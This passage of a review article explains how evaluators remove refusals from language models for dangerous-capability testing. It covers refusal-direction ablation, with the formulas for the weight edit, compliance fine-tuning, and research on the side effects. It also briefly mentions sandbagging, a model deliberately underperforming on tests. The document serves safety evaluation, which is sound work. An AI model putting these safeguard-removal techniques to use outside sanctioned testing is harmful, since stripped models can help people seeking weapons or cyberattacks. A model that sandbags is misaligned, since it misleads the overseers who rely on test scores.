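# Removing refusals from AI models for capability testing: refusal-direction ablation and compliance fine-tuning

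## Why evaluators need models that do not refuse

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, mainly to keep them from helping with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes. Developers, governments and independent testers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how much a model could help someone who meant to do harm. When a model refuses a test question, evaluators have no answer to grade. They therefore look for a compliant variant, a version of the model altered to answer requests that the released version refuses. Some methods delete the internal signal that drives refusal, and others train the model further on compliant answers. Either alteration may also damage the model's knowledge or reasoning, in which case the test understates the danger.

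### How training produces refusals

A model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and it picks up the chemistry, biology and programming that writing contains. Post-training then shapes how it responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which refuse harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, so the model refuses more often if they prefer refusals to harmful answers. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can also learn to consider safety policies in that reasoning. OpenAI describes this technique, which it calls deliberative alignment, in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. Some refusals come from outside the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen,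 Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can run a separate classifier that detects a dangerous topic and returns an automatic non-answer.

None of these steps is meant to remove knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) lists refusal training separately from "capability suppression", the deletion of the dangerous ability itself, which it describes as technically elusive so far. A model that has learned to refuse a chemistry question usually still has the knowledge needed to answer it.

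SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model that share a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) but have different safeguards. One test measured whether an agent could evade the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. The three configurations with production safeguards refused every request. The "railfree" variant, which had no biological safeguards, refused none and scored 69.8%. An evaluator with only a production version would have learned that the safeguards worked on those requests, but not how well the model could do the task without them.

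Evaluators use the word elicitation for the effort to get a model to show the most it can do on a test. In its guidelines on the subject, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI agents, sorts failures by how readily more effort would fix them. Ethical refusals count as "spurious" failures, in the same class as software bugs, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept counts as a real one. METR called these recommendations informed guesses, which it had not tested by experiment, but developers have since adopted much the same view of refusals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing a version with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals on its dangerous-capability tests, and to treating any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. (OpenAI was preparing another version of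 the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

Often there is no version of a model from before it was trained to refuse. Bowen and colleagues note that developers may train for refusal and other goals at the same time, so someone has to build the non-refusing version on purpose. Evaluators want to remove only the refusals, but going back to the base model, which was trained only to predict text, would also lose the capabilities gained in post-training. In a separate study of GPT-4, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's post-training had raised the model's performance on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

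### Where compliant variants come from

The developer can give evaluators a model that does not refuse, usually a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow the user's intent whatever the harm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a form of black-box access, meaning the evaluator sends queries and reads answers but cannot see the model's internals. It also notes the risk that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a real cyberattack. Outside evaluators get a helpful-only model only if the developer agrees, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access in general as being at the developer's discretion.

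Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed about elicitation for their leading models. Anthropic reported using helpful-only variants in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reported using them where relevant, without specifying which tests. According to the comparison, Google DeepMind reported only other techniques, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not mention elicitation.

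A model with a label such as "helpful-only" may still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues observe that Anthropic had described a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models without defining how low, and that models Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. Giving trusted customers lighter safeguards is also different from removing refusals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application, but that arrangement alone does not mean Mythos never refuses. Evaluators need to know each variant's residual refusal, the share of harmful test requests it still declines.

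When a model has open weights, meaning that the developer publishes its parameters for download, an evaluator can make a non-refusing variant without asking anyone. Directional ablation removes the part of the model's internal activations that lies along the refusal direction, the direction in which refused and answered requests differ most on average. Compliance fine-tuning trains the model further, often through LoRA, which trains a small correction and leaves the original weights fixed. The evaluator must then show that the alteration did not damage the model, since nobody else has checked.

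Fine-tuning access lies between the two. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the evaluator train a private copy on data the evaluator chooses. Charnock and colleagues count this as grey-box access and specify that the fine-tuning be unfiltered, whereas Bowen and colleagues note that ordinary commercial services typically moderate what customers may train on. The evaluator gets a more reliable estimate of the worst case, but the developer risks the training data leaking and helping someone else. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes prompting a helpful-only model, which a developer can reuse across many tests, from fine-tuning for one particular capability. Fine-tuning for a capability can make a model better at the task as well as more willing to do it, so a higher score afterward does not necessarily come from removing refusals.

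### What refusals do to a score

Most tests count a refused question as a wrong one. The score is then a product of two quantities:

score = compliance rate × accuracy when complying

The compliance rate is the share of questions the model answers, and accuracy when complying is the share of those answers that are right.

In an invented example, a released model would get 60% of a test's questions right if it answered them all, but it answers only 30% of them, so it scores 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. An evaluator removes the refusals, and the altered model answers 98% of the questions. The alteration also reduces the model's ability, and its accuracy falls to 48%, so it scores 0.98 × 0.48 = 0.47.

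Removing refusals more than doubled the score, to 0.47, but this is still 0.13 below the original model's true ability of 0.60. Residual refusal accounts for about 0.01 of the shortfall (the 2% of questions still refused, times 0.60), and capability loss, the fall in accuracy caused by the removal itself, accounts for the other 0.12. Someone who saw only the two scores would probably call the removal a success. But if the developer had set its danger threshold at 0.50, the altered model would have passed as safe even though the original's ability was above the threshold.

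Without the altered model, an evaluator could still get an upper bound, because METR's guidelines allow runs that failed for a spurious reason to count as successes. In the example, counting the 0.70 that the released model refused would raise its score from 0.18 to 0.88. The true score lies somewhere between the two, and that range is too wide to base a decision on.

Another option is to drop the refused questions and report accuracy on the rest. SecureBio does this and calls the results refusal-corrected. On a virology test, four GPT-6.2 Astra variants with different safeguards scored between about 59% and 62% after the correction, as one would expect if the safeguards affected the model's willingness to answer but not its skill. The method assumes that the answered questions are as hard as the refused ones. A model that refuses the most hazardous questions may well be refusing the most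 difficult ones, in which case its accuracy on the rest overstates its ability. If the compliance rate is near zero, almost no answers remain to average. The formula also has no separate term for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, so an intentionally wrong answer counts as compliance and lowers the accuracy.

### How evaluators measure the two factors

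Evaluators need care to tell a refusal from a failure. The simplest method is to search the output for phrases such as "I cannot", which is how *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) measures refusal. But a model may use those words because it lacks a tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore records "capability limitations" separately from refusals on grounds of harm, and allows one answer to contain both. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a finer scheme, in which a language model sorts answers to harmless requests into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Unhelpful compliance is a problem for capability tests because it raises the compliance rate but lowers measured accuracy. Charnock and colleagues add that reading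 the chain of thought, where evaluators can, helps them tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a true limit on a model's capability.

A few tests and measures recur throughout the research on compliant variants:

- A judge model is a language model that grades whether an answer refuses, complies or is useful.
- StrongREJECT is an automated grader, with its own set of harmful requests, that scores how far an answer gives real help.
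- WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with questions mild enough that most models answer them.
- MMLU covers general knowledge, with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic problems in words.
- GPQA poses graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine.
- TruthfulQA asks questions to which popular misconceptions suggest a false answer.
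- KL divergence measures how far the altered model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. If the original gives each possible next token x (a word or piece of a word) the probability p(x), and the altered model gives it q(x), the divergence is the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) over all x, and it is zero when the two agree exactly.

Unchanged scores on MMLU and GSM8K are limited evidence that removing refusals preserved a model's capabilities. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports an experiment with the opposite aim, which intervened on a running model to make it safer. Scores on those two tests barely changed, but the pass rate fell on tests of coding and software tool use.

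### Testing before and after mitigation

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued that companies should publish each model's capabilities before safety measures and its behaviour after them. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the released version wherever the released version does not refuse. Anyone with both a compliant variant and the released version can check the second condition by comparing them on harmless tasks.

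To illustrate the proposal, they compared four then-current models on chemistry. They had no pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP's chemistry section, which the released models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests closer to what a malicious user might ask. They kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked unsafe and graded the models' answers with StrongREJECT. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and the other three with 10–15%.

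GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, but GPT-4o was much more compliant, and testing only knowledge or only compliance would have missed this. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, the paper argues, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any deployment, o1 may be safe behind an interface if its weights are secure, and the other two models might be safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80% instead, all four models are acceptable, though GPT-4o's compliance is still a warning about more capable future models.

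The authors stress that these figures are illustrations. Ten to fifteen per cent of 39 requests is only four to six requests, so the ranking among the three low scorers means little, though GPT-4o's lead over them is too large to dismiss for that reason. The formula above, which multiplies a model's accuracy by its compliance, cannot be used here because the two numbers come from different sets of questions. Multiple-choice questions also get round refusals by setting an easier task. Picking the right option from a list shows that a model has some knowledge, but not how much help it would give in a long exchange.

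One objection to double reporting is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety, either that the model lacks the ability or, perhaps, that it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that the other measurement is still useful for planning, since safeguards can fail and the next model may be more capable. A more practical objection is that a helpful-only version made just for reporting is another dangerous model that could be stolen. They propose strict security and restricted access, which is a reasonable but brief reply that will mainly persuade people who already trust the developer's security.

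The paper's appendix describes how the team made the missing kind of model, one that does not refuse, by fine-tuning five open-weight Llama 3 models to comply. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning. AdvBench, in the table, is a standard set of harmful requests.

| Llama model | AdvBench refusal rate | Refusal rate, open-ended chemistry | Accuracy, multiple-choice chemistry | Accuracy, open-ended chemistry |
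|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1B | 0.98 → 0.01 | 0.74 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
| 3.2, 3B | 0.99 → 0.02 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| 3.1, 8B | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.18 → 0.15 |
| 3.1, 70B | 0.85 → 0.06 | 0.46 → 0.08 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| 3.3, 70B | 0.69 → 0.05 | 0.64 → 0.21 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.15 → 0.23 |

Refusals mostly disappeared and multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, so Bowen and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning affected capability only minimally. The accuracy results are fair evidence of this for the three larger models, but the two smallest scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

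The results in the open-ended column are stranger. The 8B model went from answering 20% of the requests to answering 92%. By the formula, its score should have more than quadrupled if its accuracy on the requests it answered had stayed the same, but the score fell slightly. Either the new answers were much worse than the old ones or the grading was unreliable, and the authors think unreliable grading is more likely. There is some evidence for this, since the untouched 3B model received an accuracy of 0.18 even though it answered only 16% of the requests.

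## The refusal direction: the 2024 study of thirteen chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced directional ablation as a way to switch off refusals without further training. They studied thirteen open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction in the internal activations that seemed to control refusal. Removing it made the model much more willing to answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Scores on most capability tests hardly changed after ablation, but those on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell in all thirteen models.

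### Finding the direction

A language model keeps a vector (a list of thousands of numbers) for each token of the text. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. This running total is called the residual stream, and it carries information from each layer to later ones.

Many researchers think that a model represents a concept by moving the vector along a particular direction, and that it moves further when the concept is more strongly present. To find a direction connected with refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream just after the end of each instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer, and took the difference between the two averages:

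r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They did this at every layer and at several token positions, which gave many candidates for r. They then chose among these using a smaller, separate set of instructions. The chosen candidate had to stop refusals when removed and cause them when added. Removing it also had to leave output on harmless instructions nearly unchanged, as measured by KL divergence. They excluded the last layers because deleting a direction there might only block the words that open a refusal.

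The team chose each direction partly because deleting it did little harm, so deleting a carelessly chosen one might do more. They checked for harm by comparing only the model's first-token probabilities, with and without the direction, on 32 ordinary instructions.

A difference of averages captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of instructions, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones in subject and danger as well as in whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might really represent harm or danger. They found some evidence for this in four base models, which had not yet had safety training. The direction was already strongly present on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones, so safety training probably made use of an existing representation. If the direction does represent danger, deleting it could reduce the model's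 understanding of hazardous subjects, which dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to test.

### Deleting it from the activations and from the weights

To ablate the direction, one first scales r to length 1. The dot product r·x then says how far an activation x extends along r, and subtracting that much of r leaves no component in that direction:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

A three-dimensional example is enough to show how this works. Let x = (2, 1, 3) and let r be the unit vector (0.6, 0.8, 0).

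- The dot product is r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.
- The part of x that lies along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0).
- Subtracting it gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3).

The dot product of r and x′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so x′ has no component along r. The third number is unchanged because the third number in r is 0.

Arditi and colleagues applied this operation after every addition to the residual stream, at every layer and token. Doing so requires control of the model while it runs, but the same change can go into the weights permanently, the form popularly called abliteration. Each component that writes to the stream does so through a matrix W, which turns the component's internal result t into the vector Wt that it adds. Replacing W with

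W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

removes the part of every such addition that lies along r. (Here rᵀ is r written as a row, so rᵀW lists how far each column of W extends along r.) If the first vector in the stream has no component along r and no later addition has one, the total never acquires one.

In the same example, suppose the next layer would add (1, 0.5, −1) to the stream. The dot product of this vector with r is 1, so the edited layer adds (0.4, −0.3, −1) instead, and the stream becomes (0.8, −0.6, 3) + (0.4, −0.3, −1) = (1.2, −0.9, 2). Making the original addition and then ablating the total gives the same result. The total is (2, 1, 3) + (1, 0.5, −1) = (3, 1.5, 2), which extends 3 units along r, and subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (1.2, −0.9, 2). Because the two procedures are equivalent, test results for one also hold for the other.

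The edit requires no gradient training and no examples of harmful answers, only harmful and harmless instructions. Evaluators therefore do not have to write or generate dangerous text to train on.

### What else the projection removes

Ablation deletes everything along r, including any part of a useful feature that points the same way. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

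Suppose the model represents some useful property of the text along f = (1, 0, 0). Its cosine with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.6. Ablation turns one unit of f into

(1, 0, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.64, −0.48, 0)

so the feature keeps 64% of its strength along its own direction. The −0.48 is a side effect in a direction where the feature originally had no component, and it could disturb whatever the model represents there. In general, a feature whose cosine with r is c keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its strength: 99% at a cosine of 0.1, 91% at 0.3 and only 19% at 0.9.

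Most features should have little overlap with r. In a stream of 5,000 numbers, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so ablating one would reduce the other's strength by about 0.02%. This is a good reason to expect arithmetic or grammar to survive. But the features that the model uses alongside refusal do not have random directions relative to r, so an evaluator would expect any damage to be concentrated in them.

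The damage has to be measured because it can't be calculated from how much strength a feature loses. When a feature keeps 64% of its strength, the model may make few extra mistakes if later layers can work with only a trace of it, or many if they stop responding to it below some level. The calculation also covers only one point in the stream, and a change there can alter what later layers write.

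### Testing whether the direction controls refusal

To test whether refusal depends on the direction, Arditi and colleagues ablated it while each model answered 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They scored the answers by searching for stock refusal phrases and by running Llama Guard 2, a classifier that detects harmful content. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share the classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ partly because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round.

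They then tested whether the direction was enough to produce refusal by adding r to the activations while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. Models that normally answered such instructions now refused. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, and its response gave the reason that yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. They also showed that the edit does more than suppress certain phrases, since an edited Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence word for word when asked.

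Another of their experiments casts some doubt on "necessary". They gave edited models 159 harmful requests from another dataset, HarmBench, and used a classifier to judge how often the models complied. Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of the requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but with only 4.4% when it had its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. For Llama-2 7B the figures were 79.9% and 22.6%. The edited weights could not write to the refusal direction in either condition, so these models apparently had another way to refuse. Qwen 7B and 14B still complied with most requests under the Llama-2 prompt. Residual refusal therefore depends on both the model and its system prompt, and an evaluator has to measure it under the same prompt as the capability test.

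### Effects on capability

The researchers ran several standard tests on each model before and after the edit. The table gives the percentage scores for the largest model in each family. ARC consists of multiple-choice questions from school science exams.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
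| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

On the first three tests, no model in the table lost more than 1.4 points, and several gained slightly. On TruthfulQA, every model lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points.

The results for the smaller models are similar on average but less uniform. Across all thirteen models, the mean change was −0.5 points on MMLU, −0.3 on ARC and −0.8 on GSM8K. The main exception was Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell by about an eighth, from 48.1 to 41.8. It also lost 2.0 points on MMLU, and both drops were reported as statistically significant. The other Qwen models had no comparable loss on GSM8K, so an evaluator would have had to test Qwen 7B itself to find this one.

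Arditi and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the tokens that actually come next in a text. On answers that the original Llama-3 8B had written to harmless instructions, ablation raised the model's loss from 0.195 to 0.213. Yi 34B's loss rose more, from 0.191 to 0.259. A cruder method, subtracting the whole vector r from the activations at one layer, raised Llama-3 8B's loss to 0.441. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, even on harmless inputs whose activations contain little of r, whereas ablation removes only the component along r that is present. The team also used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3 8B to comply, which raised its loss to 0.273. This was a single fine-tuning run on one model, so it is weak evidence about which family of methods does less damage.

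The researchers used several measures because they consider each of them flawed. They also warn that the findings may not extend to larger or proprietary models. All thirteen models were ordinary chat models from 2024 or earlier, and models that reason at length before answering raise further problems.

### The drop on TruthfulQA

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA common in this research measures the probability a model assigns to each of several true and false answers, without showing it a list to choose from. The score is the true answers' share of the total probability. It can therefore fall because the model has lost factual knowledge, or because the model has become more likely to state a popular falsehood that it could still identify as false.

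The drop in TruthfulQA scores is larger and more persistent than the table suggests. Over all thirteen models it ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points, with a mean of about 3.2. Within each family, larger models lost less. Qwen's loss, for example, shrank steadily from 4.6 points at 1.8 billion parameters to 1.4 at 72 billion. Newer models do not follow this pattern. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the edit on models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. The loss was 3.6 points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7.5 in the 14B version, and both Gemma 2 models lost about 8. The forum post *what does abliteration actually cost* tested a publicly available edit of a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, and found a loss of 0.7 points on MMLU but 6.9 on TruthfulQA. Whoever made that edit may have chosen the direction less carefully, so the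 size of the loss is not directly comparable, but TruthfulQA again fell more than MMLU.

Arditi and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the drop. TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so a model without refusals would probably answer them differently. In one example they give, the question assumes that the government is lying about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the assumption. The edited version said there was no definitive proof, but then suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. The edit had evidently not removed the model's knowledge of the evidence, but had made it more likely to go along with the question. This single example cannot account for the whole drop.

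A 2026 forum write-up argues more systematically that the edited models still have the knowledge. Its author edited four models and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was right 87.3% of the time before the edit and 86.7% after it. Yet the share of questions on which the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a false one fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. The change was larger when Qwen wrote its own answers to 790 TruthfulQA questions and two judge models checked them. The share of its answers that contained a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6%. On the same test, the share rose from 42.2% to 47.7% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and did not rise in Gemma 2 9B. Many of the new errors were invented details in otherwise correct answers. For example,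 when asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen said that no composer is on record, and the edited one named somebody.

The write-up has one author, who made only one edit per model. According to a notice on its page, the forum automatically rejected it under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. The numbers need replication before an evaluator relies on them. They also partly conflict with those of Wollschläger and colleagues, who found one of their largest TruthfulQA losses in Gemma 2 9B. The two used different scoring, which may explain the disagreement.

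Even if the probe results are right, they establish less than the author claims. A feature whose cosine with r is 0.6 keeps 64% of its strength after ablation, and a probe can usually still read the weakened signal, especially one refitted to the edited model. The model's later layers are not refitted. A high probe score therefore shows that information about truth is still present, but not that the model can use it as well as before. The free-form results could reflect either a change in how readily the model asserts falsehoods or a partial loss of access to that information.

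There is other evidence that ablation changes a model's tendencies on tasks where refusal never arises. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had original and edited models predict whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in a given week. The experiment covered 18 weeks and 21,600 decisions, using the same prompt and software throughout. No model refused any of these questions, so Fafuła attributes the differences between the original and edited models to side effects of the edit. The results show that the edit can affect judgements unrelated to harm. They don't show a loss of skill, because a shift towards predicting rises or falls is not in itself a loss of skill, and weekly share prices are so hard to predict that the task is a poor test of it.

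How an evaluator should respond to the TruthfulQA drop depends on its cause. If the edited model has lost the knowledge, nothing the evaluator tries will make it show the original's full ability. If it has only become more willing to guess, better prompts, or several attempts with a check on each, might recover the right answer. Until someone does that work, the score understates the original's ability in both cases, because a confident invention in a technical answer is still an error.

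The check on harmless instructions is unlikely to catch the problem because it compares the first token of answers to ordinary requests, while the drop appears on questions with a false or contested premise. A stricter version may still help. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a direction that removed refusals while keeping the KL divergence on harmless instructions low over a longer stretch of the answer. Ablating that direction instead made the drop in TruthfulQA score about 40% smaller on average, from roughly 5.6 points to 3.1 across seven models. Some of the drop remained, so low divergence on harmless text does not guarantee that the model is undamaged.

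### One direction, several, or a cone

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof that each model has a direction that works, though perhaps not the best one. They did not show that it is the only one. Researchers have since disagreed about how models represent refusal, and the answer affects how much an edit has to remove.

Some later work supports the view that a single direction controls refusal. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* used malicious and harmless English prompts translated into 14 languages, and reports that the refusal direction is universal across them. If models had separate refusal mechanisms for different kinds of input, one would expect to see them when comparing languages. On this view, an evaluator has to delete only one direction, and features at right angles to it are unchanged at that point in the residual stream.

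Wollschläger and colleagues reached a different conclusion by changing the search method. Instead of averaging activations, they started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step until it met three conditions: ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left other answers much as they were. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction behaves this way. Such a region is a cone, the set of all combinations

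λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the basis vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative (and at least one is positive). In every model they tested they found cones of up to five dimensions. The results worsened as they added dimensions, however, with more of the directions sampled from a cone failing to stop refusals, and the decline was faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

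The directions in a cone might all act through one mechanism, even if they are at right angles to each other. The authors tested a direction perpendicular to the one from the difference of means, and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute their output from what earlier layers have left in the stream. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the other just as strongly expressed at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this standard. Each reduced refusals by itself, though those found later were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several at once removed more refusals than ablating any one of them, as would be expected if they belonged to separate mechanisms.

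These results are good evidence that the difference-of-means direction is not unique. They are weaker evidence for fully separate mechanisms, because the researchers trained every direction on the same target answers, which they had generated using the original refusal direction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

The cone has mixed implications for collateral damage. If one ablation leaves some refusals in place, an evaluator may need to delete several directions, and the losses add up. When the deleted directions are at right angles to one another, a feature keeps a fraction

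1 − (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

of its strength, where c₁ to cₙ are its cosines with each of them. A cosine of 0.3 with a single deleted direction leaves 91%. A cosine of 0.3 with each of four leaves 64%, the same as a cosine of 0.6 with one. And because right angles do not guarantee independence, the true damage could be greater after later layers have reacted. On the other hand, if many directions control refusal, the evaluator can choose the one that does least harm, which is how Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the loss on TruthfulQA.

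Another complication is that models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety-related refusals tended to cluster together.

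Yet adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. As the team increased the strength, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. At the strengths the team reports for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. With almost everything refused, differences between the directions would be hard to see, so these figures alone are weak evidence of a single shared control.

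The ablation results are more informative for an evaluator. After the team removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. On a pooled set of prompts, removing the main safety direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds turned 70% to 87% into answers. The 2% to 14% range is surprisingly low compared with the near-total effect that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama-3 8B, even allowing for the non-safety prompts in the pool. The outcome seems to depend heavily on which prompts define the direction, so an evaluator who follows a published recipe with different prompts may not get the same residual refusal rate.

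To explain the pattern, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They found a small core of features common to all the kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one or a few kinds. On their account, both sides can be partly right, because deleting a direction that contains most of the shared core acts like a single switch even though refusal has many underlying parts.

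Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, reached a similar view by comparing Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for these two kinds of refusal had a cosine of only 0.25. The difference-of-means direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the harmful-request direction and 0.24 with the other, and they interpret it as a mixture of components. Disabling features aligned with the harmful-request direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Disabling those aligned with the other direction reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The separation is clear, but the exact cosines deserve little weight because the study fitted each direction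 using ten prompts per category and tested the effects on only 10 to 20.

If there is a shared core, deleting it could also weaken a model's habit of declining when it lacks information or when a question makes no sense. This might explain why an edited model would name a composer for an anonymous tune, though nobody has yet shown that it does. If so, the signal for declining to answer should overlap with the signal for knowing the answer, but the evidence for this differs between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict from activations whether a model would answer factual questions correctly. In Llama 3.2 3B, on the PopQA question set, the probe beat the best prediction from the prompt alone by about 25 percentage points. Leaving out the questions the model declined reduced this advantage only to about 21 points, so most of the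 signal concerned correctness, not refusal. In Qwen3 the two looked more like a single signal, but there were too few refusals to be confident. The models were declining factual questions, not dangerous requests, so the results bear only indirectly on safety refusals, but they suggest that the same edit could damage one model's factual judgement and leave another's largely intact.

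## Fine-tuning away refusals: the experiments of 2023

When directional ablation appeared in 2024, researchers already knew that a little further training could remove refusals. In October and November 2023, four groups fine-tuned chat models on small sets of examples, and the models then answered most of the harmful requests they had refused before. The groups mainly wanted to warn developers about misuse, so they concentrated on how little training removing refusals took, but each group also tested whether the altered models were still capable.

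### What the training changes

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from pairs of a request and an example answer. At each point in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the example's actual tokens more likely, which means lowering the loss

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request, yₜ is token number t of the example answer, and the sum runs over the whole answer. Compliance fine-tuning usually pairs requests that the model would refuse with answers that do what the request asks.

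Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the cheaper alternative, in which the correction to a weight matrix W is the product of two small matrices:

W′ = W + BA

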